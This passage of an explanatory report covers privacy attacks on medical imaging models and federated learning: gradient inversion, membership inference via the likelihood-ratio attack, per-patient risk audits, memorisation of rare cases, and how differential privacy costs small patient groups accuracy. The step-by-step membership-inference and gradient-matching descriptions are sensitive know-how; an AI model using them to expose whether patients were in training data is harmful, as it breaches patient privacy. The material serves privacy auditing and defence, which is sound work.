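Here $g$ is the gradient that the site sent, $x$ is the attacker's guess at the image, $y$ is its label, and $d$ measures how far apart two gradients are. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the pixels to bring that gradient closer to $g$. After thousands of adjustments, the noise may turn into the patient's X-ray. The aggregator can do this while following the protocol, because it has the model and receives the updates.

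Ordinary training conditions make the search harder. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the attack's error that grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of pixels. Increasing the batch from one image to 16 makes that part of the limit four times as large. The proof assumes a much simpler search than a real network presents, but in the paper's experiments the error also rose with larger batches and larger images. The attack also did worse on well-trained models, on batches in which many images shared a label, and when sites trained for several steps before sending an update.

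Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern image networks at their standard resolution, using a batch of one photograph whose label was known. They recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one network, and adding a second photograph to the batch reduced that picture to noise. Small or older networks and low-resolution images were sometimes much easier to attack. The researchers warn that common medical imaging set-ups resemble these vulnerable cases, so the results for the five modern networks may not apply to them. They also left out attackers who know in advance roughly what the images look like, as anyone attacking a chest X-ray model would.

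*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a newer, far stronger attack that uses an idea from error-correcting codes to calculate the images directly instead of searching for them. It recovered 94% to 100% of batches of up to 128 everyday photographs, together with the labels. Guo and colleagues had considered direct calculation impractical because it relied on a server that tampered with the model, which sites could detect, but this attack only observes an honestly trained network.

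The attack, however, needs the gradient from a single step. In federated averaging, a site usually takes many steps and sends only their combined effect. With batches of 32, one pass through the data takes 250 steps at a hospital with 8,000 images but only 16 at a hospital with 500, so the small hospital's update is closer to what the attack requires. Taking more steps does not guarantee safety. Valadi and colleagues cite an attack that recovered data from several local passes, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes work on leaks that accumulate over several rounds.

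The most direct medical evidence comes from *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026), a study of a federated model that turns brain MRI scans into artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Even when the researchers cut the batch to one slice to help the attacker, the search attack recovered only the rough shape of the anatomy. The rebuilt slices scored about 0.16 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The experiment used an early version of the search attack, so it does not show how well the network would resist an attack by direct calculation.

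Regulators have had to judge these risks while the evidence was still changing. In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers trained a model together to predict readmission after heart failure. According to Valadi and colleagues, the data protection authority concluded in 2023 that the model's parameters might let one provider reconstruct private information from the other, and the project ended without an extension. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that projects assess their specific risks. For a hospital, that means testing the risks with its own network, image size and number of local steps.

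### How to test whether a patient was in the training data

Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. In its simplest form, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this on a model trained on small everyday photographs. The guesses were right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of photographs with the lowest error, because a model gets easy photographs right whether or not it trained on them.

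Their *likelihood-ratio attack* allows for how easy each record is:

1. The attacker trains many models on similar data, some with the patient's record and some without it.
2. For each model, the attacker notes the confidence $p$ in the correct diagnosis and converts it to a score, $s=\log(p/(1-p))$.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the record, and another to the scores of the rest.
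4. The attacker gets the target model's score for the record and compares the heights of the two curves at that point.

The comparison is a ratio:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\text{likelihood of } s \text{ if the model trained on the record}}{\text{likelihood of } s \text{ if it did not}}$$

Suppose models trained without an unusual X-ray give it an average score of 1.0, a confidence of 73%, and models trained with it give an average of 2.5, or 92%. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A score of 2.4 from the target model is then about 49 times as likely if the model trained on the X-ray as if it didn't. For an ordinary X-ray, the averages might be 1.0 and 1.1. A score of 1.1 is then only 1.02 times as likely if the model trained on the X-ray, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

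An attack's average accuracy over all patients hides differences in risk between them. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, but the first completely exposes one person in a thousand, while the second is useless.

The reliability of a positive result also depends on what share of the candidates were in the training data. For example, an attack might flag 12% of the people who were in it and 0.1% of those who were not. With 50,000 people in each group, it flags 6,000 correctly and 50 wrongly. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 candidates were in the training data, it flags 120 correctly and 99 wrongly, so almost half of the people it flags were not in the data.

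Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that this problem often makes the likelihood-ratio attack much less reliable than earlier tests suggested. Standard precautions against overfitting and starting from a model already trained on other images weakened the attack further. The records it flagged also changed from one training run to the next, although rankings of risk were more stable. The tests used everyday photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, but no medical data. An attacker who already knows that a patient was treated at one of the participating hospitals also starts with better odds than these low membership rates imply.

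### An audit of individual patients

Knolle, Menten and colleagues audited models trained on seven clinical datasets and measured the privacy risk for each patient separately (*Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, *Nature*, June 2026). The data included chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal images, skin images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records (DHInsights, *In AI training data, underrepresented populations face greater privacy risks*, 2026). One dataset had 377,110 chest X-rays and another had 21,799 electrocardiograms (Physics World, *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*).

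Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, later adopted the audit's design and set it out in detail. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 models. For each record, they compared the two sets of scores:

$$\theta=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

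Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores with the record in or out of the training data, and $\Phi$ converts the result to a probability, $\theta$. This is the membership AUC for that one record, the chance that a model trained on the record gives it a higher score than a model not trained on it. In the example above, $\theta$ is 0.98 for the unusual X-ray and 0.56 for the ordinary one.

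Knolle and colleagues found that attacks on some patients succeeded almost every time, even where the average success rate across all patients was little better than guessing. The share of such patients rose sharply with model size. According to DHInsights, it ranged from 1 in 10,000 at the low end to 1 in 10 for the largest models tested.

The patients at high risk came disproportionately from groups with few members in the dataset, whether Knolle and colleagues grouped patients by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol. For sex, Nature Asia's *Health sciences* (2026) explains, the exposed group was whichever sex was less common in the data. DHInsights gives figures for one emergency department dataset:

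| Group | How much more common among the highest-risk records than in the whole dataset |
|---|---|
| Patients on Medicaid | 126% |
| Black patients | 31% |
| Patients with cancer | 18% |

These are relative figures, and most patients in each group may still be at low risk. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 records came from Medicaid patients. Of the 1,000 records at highest risk, 226 would then be from Medicaid patients, rather than the 100 expected from their share of all records. That is 2.3% of Medicaid records, compared with 0.9% of the rest.

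According to the Technical University of Munich's *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the patient's record, and enough computing power to train comparison models. Since the attacker already has the record, they learn only that the patient was in the training data. Ben Glocker, who co-wrote the audit, told Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, that this may reveal little if the model was trained on a broad population. But if the model predicts the success of cancer immunotherapy from routine blood tests, being in the training data could reveal that the patient has cancer.

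The audit is directly relevant to the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymous models, which covers every person in the training set, not just the average person. An expert assessing a model under HIPAA would also need to look at the most exposed patients, especially if the training data cover a single disease.

Differential privacy applied to individual records reduced the risk but did not remove it. A follow-up study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), reports the same pattern and traces it to the similarity between a patient's records.

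### Why models memorise rare cases

A model *memorises* a record if it gets the record right only because it trained on it. For record $i$, with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the amount of memorisation is

$$\Pr[\text{model trained with } i \text{ predicts } y_i]-\Pr[\text{model trained without } i \text{ predicts } y_i]$$

If 95% of models trained on a particular X-ray label it correctly and only 20% of models trained without it do, the difference is 0.75. For a typical X-ray, the difference is close to zero because models can learn the same thing from thousands of similar images.

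Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model often has to memorize training examples to be accurate. Many datasets have a "long tail", meaning that a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. Accuracy is then limited mainly by having too few examples of the rare kinds.

Suppose there are 500 rare appearances on chest X-rays, each found in one patient in 10,000, together accounting for 5% of patients. In a training set of 10,000 patients, about 184 of these appearances will occur exactly once, so the model can learn each of them from only one patient. If it ignores one-off examples, it may misdiagnose future patients with those 184 appearances, who make up 1.8% of all patients. If it learns from them, its parameters contain information about 184 identifiable people.

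The model cannot memorise only the useful cases. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that during training a mislabelled X-ray looks just like the only example of a rare condition. Experiments with images and text support Feldman's argument, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

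This helps explain why the same patients can get both inaccurate predictions and poor privacy. When a hospital adds a few patients from group Y, the model improves for others like them partly because those few patients stand out. Adding many more could reduce both problems, since a patient who is unique at one hospital may closely resemble patients at another. Federated training might therefore expose some rare patients less than training at their own hospital would, although none of these audits tested this.

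### Does information about race or sex expose patients?

Askari and Golnari tested whether the information about race or sex that a model can extract from an image also makes the patient easier to single out. They studied 15,000 patients from CheXpert and 15,000 from the NIH chest X-ray collection, using three large networks, BiomedCLIP, DINOv2 and RAD-DINO, that had been trained earlier on other tasks and were left unchanged. Each network turned an X-ray into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers, and a small added model called a *head* learned to make diagnoses from it.

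For each combination of network and head, they trained 200 heads and repeated this with three random splits of the patients. A linear head takes weighted sums of the embedding's numbers, and the larger head had an extra layer of 512 units. The table gives the results for CheXpert.

| Network and head | Diagnostic AUC | Membership AUC | Patients with a membership AUC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
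| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, larger | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| DINOv2, linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.6% |
| DINOv2, larger | 0.715 | 0.827 | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, larger | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

The larger heads leaked much more and were no better at diagnosis. Training length mattered about as much as head size. When Askari and Golnari trained the larger RAD-DINO head for 5 passes through the data instead of 30, its membership AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.694, while its diagnostic AUC stayed at 0.770. With shorter training, however, BiomedCLIP's diagnostic AUC fell by about 0.02 on the NIH images. RAD-DINO had already seen CheXpert images, so its figures on that dataset are best read as an upper limit.

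The embeddings contained a lot of demographic information. A simple model could predict sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's embeddings, and race with an AUC of 0.78. But how clearly a patient's sex, race or age group showed in the embedding did not predict how exposed the patient was. Askari and Golnari ruled out a meaningful link in all 72 comparisons on CheXpert. On the NIH images, the only exceptions involved age, where patients whose age showed more clearly were slightly less exposed.

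Erasing the demographic information that a linear model could read improved fairness. The gap in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group narrowed from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. It did not improve privacy, as the membership AUC of the larger RAD-DINO head barely changed, from 0.907 to 0.913. The erasure was also incomplete, because more complex models could still recover sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings.

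Patients with many findings, rare findings or X-rays unlike anyone else's were more exposed, which fits the long-tail account, but these features left most of the differences in exposure unexplained. Patients with more X-rays also appeared more exposed, mainly because Askari and Golnari scored each patient by their most exposed image, and more images give more chances of a high score.

Knolle and colleagues' audit also found that larger models leak more and that risk is concentrated in a minority of patients. The two studies' findings on demographics seem to conflict because they address different questions. Knolle and colleagues tested whether some groups had more than their share of highly exposed patients. Askari and Golnari tested whether patients are more exposed when their demographics are easier to read. They adjusted for the size of each patient's group, so their result does not rule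 out higher risk in small groups.

Group size may explain much of the difference between the two studies' findings. According to Askari and Golnari, the audit found that group size partly explained why some groups were so common among the exposed patients. A patient from a small group has fewer similar patients in the data, and removing race from the embedding would not change that. The studies also differ in what they trained. Askari and Golnari trained only small heads, and they say their findings may not hold when the whole network learns from the patients' images.

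### When a training patient returns

Memorisation can harm a patient even if nobody attacks the model. In their follow-up study, Knolle and colleagues examined what happens when a model assesses a new test from a patient whose old records helped to train it. They used chest X-rays, emergency department records and two large collections of electrocardiograms. They divided returning patients' records into earlier and later ones and trained 200 models on the earlier records, each on a random half of the patients. They compared how models trained with and without a patient's earlier records assessed that patient's later ones.

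Having a patient's earlier records in the training data pulled later predictions towards that patient's old state of health. Most shifts were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points. For electrocardiograms, some shifts appeared on recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. For emergency department data, predictions shifted detectably on 2.25% of later records with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but on only 0.04% with logistic regression.

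The shift's effect on a patient depended on whether their health had changed. If it had not, the model looked more accurate than it was, because its training data already contained the answer. If the patient returned with a new condition, the model was more likely to miss it. A woman whose healthy mammograms helped train a screening model could in principle be at greater risk of a missed cancer later. Knolle and colleagues did not test mammograms, but they note that Germany's national screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now serves.

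The simulation produced a modest number of extra missed diagnoses, and it deliberately included many patients with new conditions. It shows that the effect exists and its direction, but not how often it would harm patients in a clinic, where a doctor also reads the scan. Knolle and colleagues did not compare patient groups, so it is unknown whether the groups most exposed to membership inference are also the most affected by this bias.

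Differential privacy again worked much better with the patient as the protected unit. Shifts remained even at an epsilon of 1 when the unit was a single record, but when it was the patient, at most two later electrocardiograms shifted at any setting tested, including an epsilon of 1,000. To protect patients this way, Knolle and colleagues kept only one record per patient, which cut one training collection from 475,512 electrocardiograms to 146,332. Discarding those records caused part of the loss in accuracy.

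A simpler remedy, not using the model on patients whose data helped train it, would be hard to carry out. Once a dataset has been de-identified, neither the developer nor the clinic can easily tell who those patients are. Telling clinics would also disclose the membership information that privacy protections are meant to hide. And if a model was trained on data from most of a country's patients, excluding them would leave few people who could benefit from it.

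Federated learning could make these patients easier to find. A hospital that trains on its own identifiable images could keep a list of the patients whose images it used and check the list when a patient returns. The list would not help if the patient went to another hospital. Keeping it would also conflict with a HIPAA waiver's requirement to destroy identifiers as early as possible, so the partners would have to justify it as a safety measure.

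### Which of these studies tested federated models?

Only Raggio and colleagues tested a medical model trained by federated learning.

| Study | Data | Federated? |
|---|---|---|
| Raggio and colleagues | Brain MRI and CT scans of 102 patients from five centres | Yes, with four centres training and one testing |
| Valadi and colleagues; Guo and colleagues; Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Mainly everyday images | Simulated updates, no medical federation |
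| Knolle and colleagues, *Nature* audit | Seven clinical datasets | No |
| Askari and Golnari | Chest X-rays | No |
| Knolle and colleagues, memorisation bias | X-rays, electrocardiograms and emergency records | No |

Raggio and colleagues also tested membership inference, with the aggregator as the attacker. For each candidate scan, the attacker calculated the gradient the scan would produce and compared its direction with that of each site's update. The attacker used the other sites' updates to estimate how much similarity to expect by chance. This identified training scans with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the centre. The attacker had the patients' original MRI and CT scans. Each centre had 14 to 29 patients, so a larger federation might leak less.

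Secure aggregation stopped this attack from working as designed, because the aggregator could no longer see any site's own update. The AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.56 at three centres and to 0.23 at the fourth, and the artificial CT scans were as good as before. An AUC as low as 0.23 means that the scores tended to rank cases in the wrong order, and an attacker who knew this could reverse them and reach 0.77. With so few patients, the 0.23 may be due to chance, but it is not clear evidence of safety.

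Secure aggregation cannot block the likelihood-ratio attack because the attack uses only the finished model's outputs. Raggio and colleagues cite earlier work in which federated models were no more resistant to membership inference than models trained on pooled data. Each partner hospital is well placed to carry out the attack, since it has the model, the training software and thousands of similar images. It may also have scans of patients who have moved between hospitals.

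## Why can differential privacy cost small groups more accuracy?

Part of the accuracy loss for small groups follows from the definition of differential privacy, whatever training method a federation uses. Models often learn a rare appearance from a single patient, and differential privacy limits how much one patient's data can influence a model. Suppose that 20% of models trained without a certain X-ray would correctly diagnose a future patient whose X-ray looks the same. With an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, adding that X-ray to the training data can multiply this share by at most 2.7, to 54%. The limit rises above 99% with five such X-rays, or with just one at an epsilon of 8.

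Groups with hundreds of members have also lost accuracy in experiments, even at an epsilon of about 6. The reasoning above applies only to patients with almost no counterparts, so it doesn't explain these losses, which result from the details of DP-SGD.

### How DP-SGD works

A developer could train a model normally and add noise to the finished parameters. However, as Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, point out, nobody has a tight estimate of how much one example can change a neural network, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD instead limits each example's influence at every training step:

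1. The software picks a random batch, giving each of the $N$ training examples the same probability $q$ of selection. The average batch size is $B=qN$.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example with respect to the parameters $w$. Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch.

$$g_i=\nabla_w\,\ell(w;x_i,y_i)$$

3. It *clips* each gradient. If the gradient's length, or norm, exceeds a limit $C$, the software shrinks it to length $C$.

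$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\ \|g_i\|/C\right)}$$

4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a bell curve to every parameter, and divides by the batch size.

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

5. It moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to $\tilde g$.
6. It works out how much of the privacy budget training has used so far.

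After clipping, one example can change the sum by at most $C$. The noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the *noise multiplier*, so it is proportional to that maximum.

Every step uses some of the budget, and epsilon grows roughly in proportion to $q\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, so training four times as long about doubles it. Abadi and colleagues give an example with a noise multiplier of 4, batches of 1% of the data, 10,000 steps and a delta of 1 in 100,000. An older method of adding up the steps gives an epsilon of 9.34. Their method, the moments accountant, gives 1.26 for the same training because its limit on the leak is tighter.

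### What clipping takes from each group

With $C=1$, clipping shrinks a gradient of norm 5 to norm 1 and leaves one of norm 0.8 unchanged. Gradients tend to be large when the model is badly wrong about an example, as it often is early in training for patients who look unlike most others.

Suppose a batch contains 950 patients from group X, each with a gradient of norm 0.8, and 50 from group Y, each with a gradient of norm 5. For simplicity, suppose all gradients within a group point the same way, at right angles to the other group's gradients.

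| | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Group X's total | 950 × 0.8 = 760 | 950 × 0.8 = 760 |
| Group Y's total | 50 × 5 = 250 | 50 × 1 = 50 |
| Length of the combined gradient | 800 | 762 |
| Angle from group X's direction | 18° | 4° |

The combined gradient loses only 5% of its length, but group Y loses 80% of its pull on the model.

Clipping can also cancel a correction meant to help group Y. Minimax training, for example, gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) note that DP-SGD has to clip gradients after weighting them, because a heavily weighted patient's gradient could otherwise exceed the limit. To give the two groups equal influence, training would multiply each gradient in group Y by 10 and each in group X by about 0.53. If every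 gradient starts at 0.8, each group's total should be 400. But clipping cuts group Y's gradients from 8 to the limit of 1, which reduces its total to 50 and its share of the influence from half to 11%.

### How noise drowns out a small group

The amount of noise in each parameter doesn't depend on how many patients the model is learning from. Suppose only one group's patients have some feature, so the model can learn it only from them. With $C=1$ and a noise multiplier of 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 4, which is about 0.004 per patient for a group of 950 and 0.08 per patient for a group of 50, or 19 times as much.

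If each patient's gradient moves the relevant parameter by 0.1, the larger group moves it by 95 in total, far more than the noise. The smaller group moves it by 5, barely more than the noise. The noise partly cancels out over many steps because it is as likely to push a parameter up as down, but the privacy budget limits the number of steps.

Changing the batch size doesn't remove the limit on how much a small group can contribute to a training step. With smaller batches, the same privacy budget allows a higher clipping limit for the same noise, but fewer of the group's patients appear in each batch. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that these two effects cancel in very long training. The most a group can contribute to a step then depends on how many members it has, and the contributions of larger groups can outweigh those of a very small one.

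### The first experiments

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested this on handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 images of each of the other digits. Without clipping or noise, the network recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced the figure for 8s to 93%. With both, at an epsilon of 6.23, the network recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

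Clipping and noise together did much more damage than either did alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that without clipping, the 8s had gradients large enough to outweigh the noise. Without noise, even clipped gradients could still adjust parts of the network that the other digits left alone. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and training with both cut each of their gradients to length 1 and added noise of similar size. The network never learned the 8s properly, so their gradients before clipping still averaged 110 in length at the end of training, compared with 11 for the common digits. Longer training used up more of the privacy budget without closing the gap.

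They found the same pattern when they trained a model to recognise gender from photographs of 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. Adding differential privacy reduced the model's accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Those 500 faces came from a different collection, so differences between the photographs may have contributed. Group size was also not the only factor. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model still recognised reptiles well, although they were fairly rare.

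### Patients near the cut-off

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, worked out how much loss each part of DP-SGD adds for a group $a$ in one training step. Leaving out a smaller clipping term, the extra loss is approximately

$$R_a\approx \eta\,\langle g_a,\ g-\bar g\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)\,\sigma^2C^2$$

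The first term is the extra loss that clipping causes for a group. The step size is $\eta$, the group's average gradient is $g_a$, and $g$ and $\bar g$ are the averages over all patients before and after clipping. The angle brackets measure how far two directions agree, so the term grows as clipping removes more of the movement that would have helped the group. In the example with 950 and 50 patients, this term is $1.0\,\eta$ for group Y and zero for group X.

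The second term, the loss added by noise, depends on $\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$. This is the total curvature of the group's loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when random noise moves the parameters. For common classifiers, the curvature is greatest for patients near the *decision boundary*, where no diagnosis is clearly the most probable. If the model gives probabilities $f_k$ to the possible diagnoses, each patient's curvature is proportional to $1-\sum_k f_k^2$. This is 0.5 for a patient with equal predicted probabilities of being ill or healthy, but only about 0.1 for one with a 95% predicted probability of being ill. A small change in the parameters can reverse the first patient's diagnosis but hardly affects the second's.

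A group can lose more accuracy even if it isn't small. For example, if a disease looks subtler in one group's images, more of that group's patients will be close to the model's decision boundary. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, a group's share of the data mattered less than the length of its gradients.

However, their proof about clipping covers only extreme cases. It assumes a simpler loss than a neural network's, and it guarantees greater harm to group Y only if that group's average gradient is long enough. If 5% of patients are in group Y, $C=1$ and group X's average gradient has length 0.8, the length of group Y's must be at least about 91. In the example it is 5, yet clipping harms only group Y.

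### A step in the wrong direction

In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022) argue that the main harm comes when clipping changes the gradient's direction. To separate this from the change in length, they trained two versions of a digit-recognition model without noise, again on data with few 8s. The version that kept the original direction at every step but used the clipped length recognised 93.5% of 8s and 99.0% of 2s. The version that used the clipped direction with the original length recognised 84.1% of 8s and 96.8% of 2s.

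Clipping repeatedly turns the combined gradient away from the groups with long gradients, so the error builds up throughout training. In the earlier example, the gradient turns from 18° to 4° at every such step. Noise, by contrast, pushes in a different random direction each time. Steps of the wrong length still lead towards a better model, and a developer can compensate by changing the step size. Some modified clipping rules aim to preserve the combined gradient's direction by shrinking every patient's gradient by the same factor.

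Group size affects accuracy partly through the size of the gradients. A small group has little influence on the average gradient, so the model learns its images late and their gradients stay large. Clipping shrinks these large gradients, which reduces the group's influence further. If a small group's images are easy to learn, their gradients soon become small and clipping removes little, but the noise is still large compared with the group's total contribution.

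### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Cummings, Gupta and colleagues proved in 2019 that no useful training procedure can guarantee both *pure* differential privacy (a delta of zero) and exact equal opportunity (identical detection rates across groups). A procedure that gives every patient the same diagnosis can satisfy both, but it is useless.

Under pure differential privacy, replacing one record can make a possible result less likely but never impossible. Replacing every record, one at a time, can make the data describe a completely different population, so any model that training could produce from the original data remains possible with the new data. A useful model may have exactly equal detection rates across groups in one population, but its rates will differ in some other population. A private training procedure that never produces an unfair model can therefore produce only useless models,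 because only those are fair in every population.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely an unfair model is, or how unfair it would be. With an epsilon of 1, replacing 100 records could reduce a model's probability to as little as $e^{-100}$ times its original value. That factor is less than 1 in $10^{43}$, but the probability is still above zero, which is enough to break a guarantee of exact fairness. The theorem doesn't apply to DP-SGD, because DP-SGD's bell-curve noise requires a delta above zero.

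*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, by Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), addresses a more practical question, which is how far privacy can move a model's fairness from that of the same model trained without it. In simplified form, their limit for group $k$ is

$$|F_k(\text{private})-F_k(\text{ordinary})|\ \le\ A_k\,\frac{\sqrt p}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

Here $F_k$ measures how much better or worse the model does for group $k$ than for everyone, $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of training records. $A_k$ is smaller if the model is confident about the group's patients. The limit holds because privacy noise moves the parameters only a bounded distance, which shrinks as the data grow, and a small move changes the diagnosis only for patients near the decision boundary. The limit applies in both directions, so with enough data privacy can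 neither harm nor improve fairness much.

At an epsilon of 1, Mangold and colleagues calculated a limit on the change in equal opportunity of 0.10 for a simple model trained on 182,339 records describing celebrity photographs, and 0.002 for one trained on about 1.5 million census records. The actual changes were smaller. But for a hospital with 10,000 records, all else being equal, the limit would be well above 1, which is too loose to be useful. The proof also requires a loss function with a single best solution, which neural networks for images do not have.

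The two theorems are compatible because one rules out a guarantee that the gap is exactly zero, and the other limits how much privacy changes the gap. A private model with a gap of 0.001 satisfies both, and so does one with a gap of 0.15 if the ordinary model's gap was also about 0.15. Mangold and colleagues add that impossibility results of this kind usually rely on unrealistic cases. For hospitals, the obstacle is more often too little data, which makes the privacy noise large compared with what the model can learn from each group's data.

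### Noise at each site or once after aggregation

In a federation, either the aggregator adds noise once to the combined update (*central noise*) or each site adds noise to its own update before sending it (*local noise*). The choice affects how large the noise is relative to a small group's contribution.

Suppose that in the federation with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 images, every site sends the sum of its clipped gradients each round. With a clipping bound of $C=1$ and a noise multiplier of 4, central noise has a standard deviation of 4. With local noise, each site adds that much, so the total noise has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt3$, or about 6.9. With 20 sites it would be about 17.9. The extra noise makes all patients' contributions harder to detect, and those of a small group are lost first.

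The small site's update is also much noisier than the others. In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026), the variance of the noise in a site's average gradient is inversely proportional to the square of its number of records. With the same privacy budget and the same fraction of images in each batch, the 500-image site needs noise with 16 times the standard deviation of the 8,000-image site's.

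Ordinary federated averaging hides this by giving the small site a weight of only 0.05. Most of group Y's patients are at that site. If the federation gives each site a weight of a third to help them, the noise in the shared model becomes about four times as large. Local noise thus makes reweighting sites for fairness reduce accuracy much more.

The alternative is to trust noisy sites less. In Xue and Yu (2026), *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, a site with $N$ records counts, up to constants, as if it had

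$$\min\left(N,\ N^2\varepsilon^2\right)$$

records when the aggregator combines the sites' estimates of the gap between groups. The table applies this to the three sites with an epsilon of 0.02. Because the formula leaves out constants, the pattern matters more than that particular epsilon.

| Site | Images | Share of images | Effective size | Share of effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 88.9% |
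| Middle | 1,500 | 15% | 900 | 10.0% |
| Small | 500 | 5% | 100 | 1.1% |

The large site loses none of its effective size, while the small site loses four fifths. The weighting is sensible if the aim is an accurate estimate for the whole federation, and the theory assumes that all sites have similar patients. In this federation, patients differ between sites, and the small site treats most of group Y. Xue and Yu also ran a simulation that divided the same 7,200 records among one to five servers, and error rose with the number of servers.

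Sites may also choose different privacy budgets. A hospital whose patients have more reason to fear exposure might set a small epsilon, which would make its updates even noisier. Xu and colleagues developed a method that selects sites with larger budgets more often, which raised accuracy by up to 10% on a standard dataset of everyday photographs. In a hospital federation, the same method could make the model learn less from the patients who most need privacy.

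With secure aggregation, each of $K$ sites can add noise with $1/K$ of the variance required for the total. But each hospital knows its own noise and can subtract it. In a federation of three, that leaves two thirds of the variance to protect the other two hospitals' patients, so the sites should add somewhat more than the minimum.

### Protecting an image, a patient or a whole site

The protected unit determines what DP-SGD clips. Abadi and colleagues treated each image and its label as the unit. To protect a patient, the software combines the gradients from all the patient's images before clipping, and to protect a site, it clips the site's whole update. In both cases the noise stays proportional to the clipping bound $C$, but there are fewer clipped contributions.

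Suppose the small site's 500 images come from 100 patients, five each. The table again uses $C=1$ and a noise multiplier of 4, and counts all of the site's data in one step.

| Protected unit | Most the site can contribute | Noise per unit of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 500 | 0.008 |
| Patient | 100 | 0.04 |
| Site | 1 | 4 |

Protecting whole patients instead of single images makes the noise five times as large relative to what this site can contribute. The loss of accuracy differs between groups if some have more images per patient. If patients in group Y have five images each and those in group X have two, group Y's maximum contribution falls to a fifth of what it was, and group X's falls to a half. Protecting only images preserves more accuracy but gives the weakest guarantee to the patients with the most scans, who are often the sickest.

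The effect on small groups is more complicated when differential privacy protects whole sites. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the usual method, which clips every participant's update to the same maximum length and adds noise to the sum. If the updates are weighted equally, a site with 500 images can influence the model as much as one with 8,000. But with three sites and a limit of 1, the summed updates have a length of at most 3, while the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 4, so the model would learn almost nothing.

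The method was designed for far larger federations. An earlier project had used 5,000 of 800,000 participants per round. For their model, which predicted the next word in online posts, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could use only 100 of 80,000 and had to accept a larger epsilon. Their private model did worse than the ordinary one for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, but better for people who used very few words. Varied writing produced long updates, which clipping shortened the most. A hospital with unusual patients could lose influence in the same way.

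For most hospital federations, the patient is a better unit of privacy protection than the site. Protecting a whole site would also hide whether a hospital took part, but hospitals usually announce that themselves.

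## What have experiments with private medical image models found?

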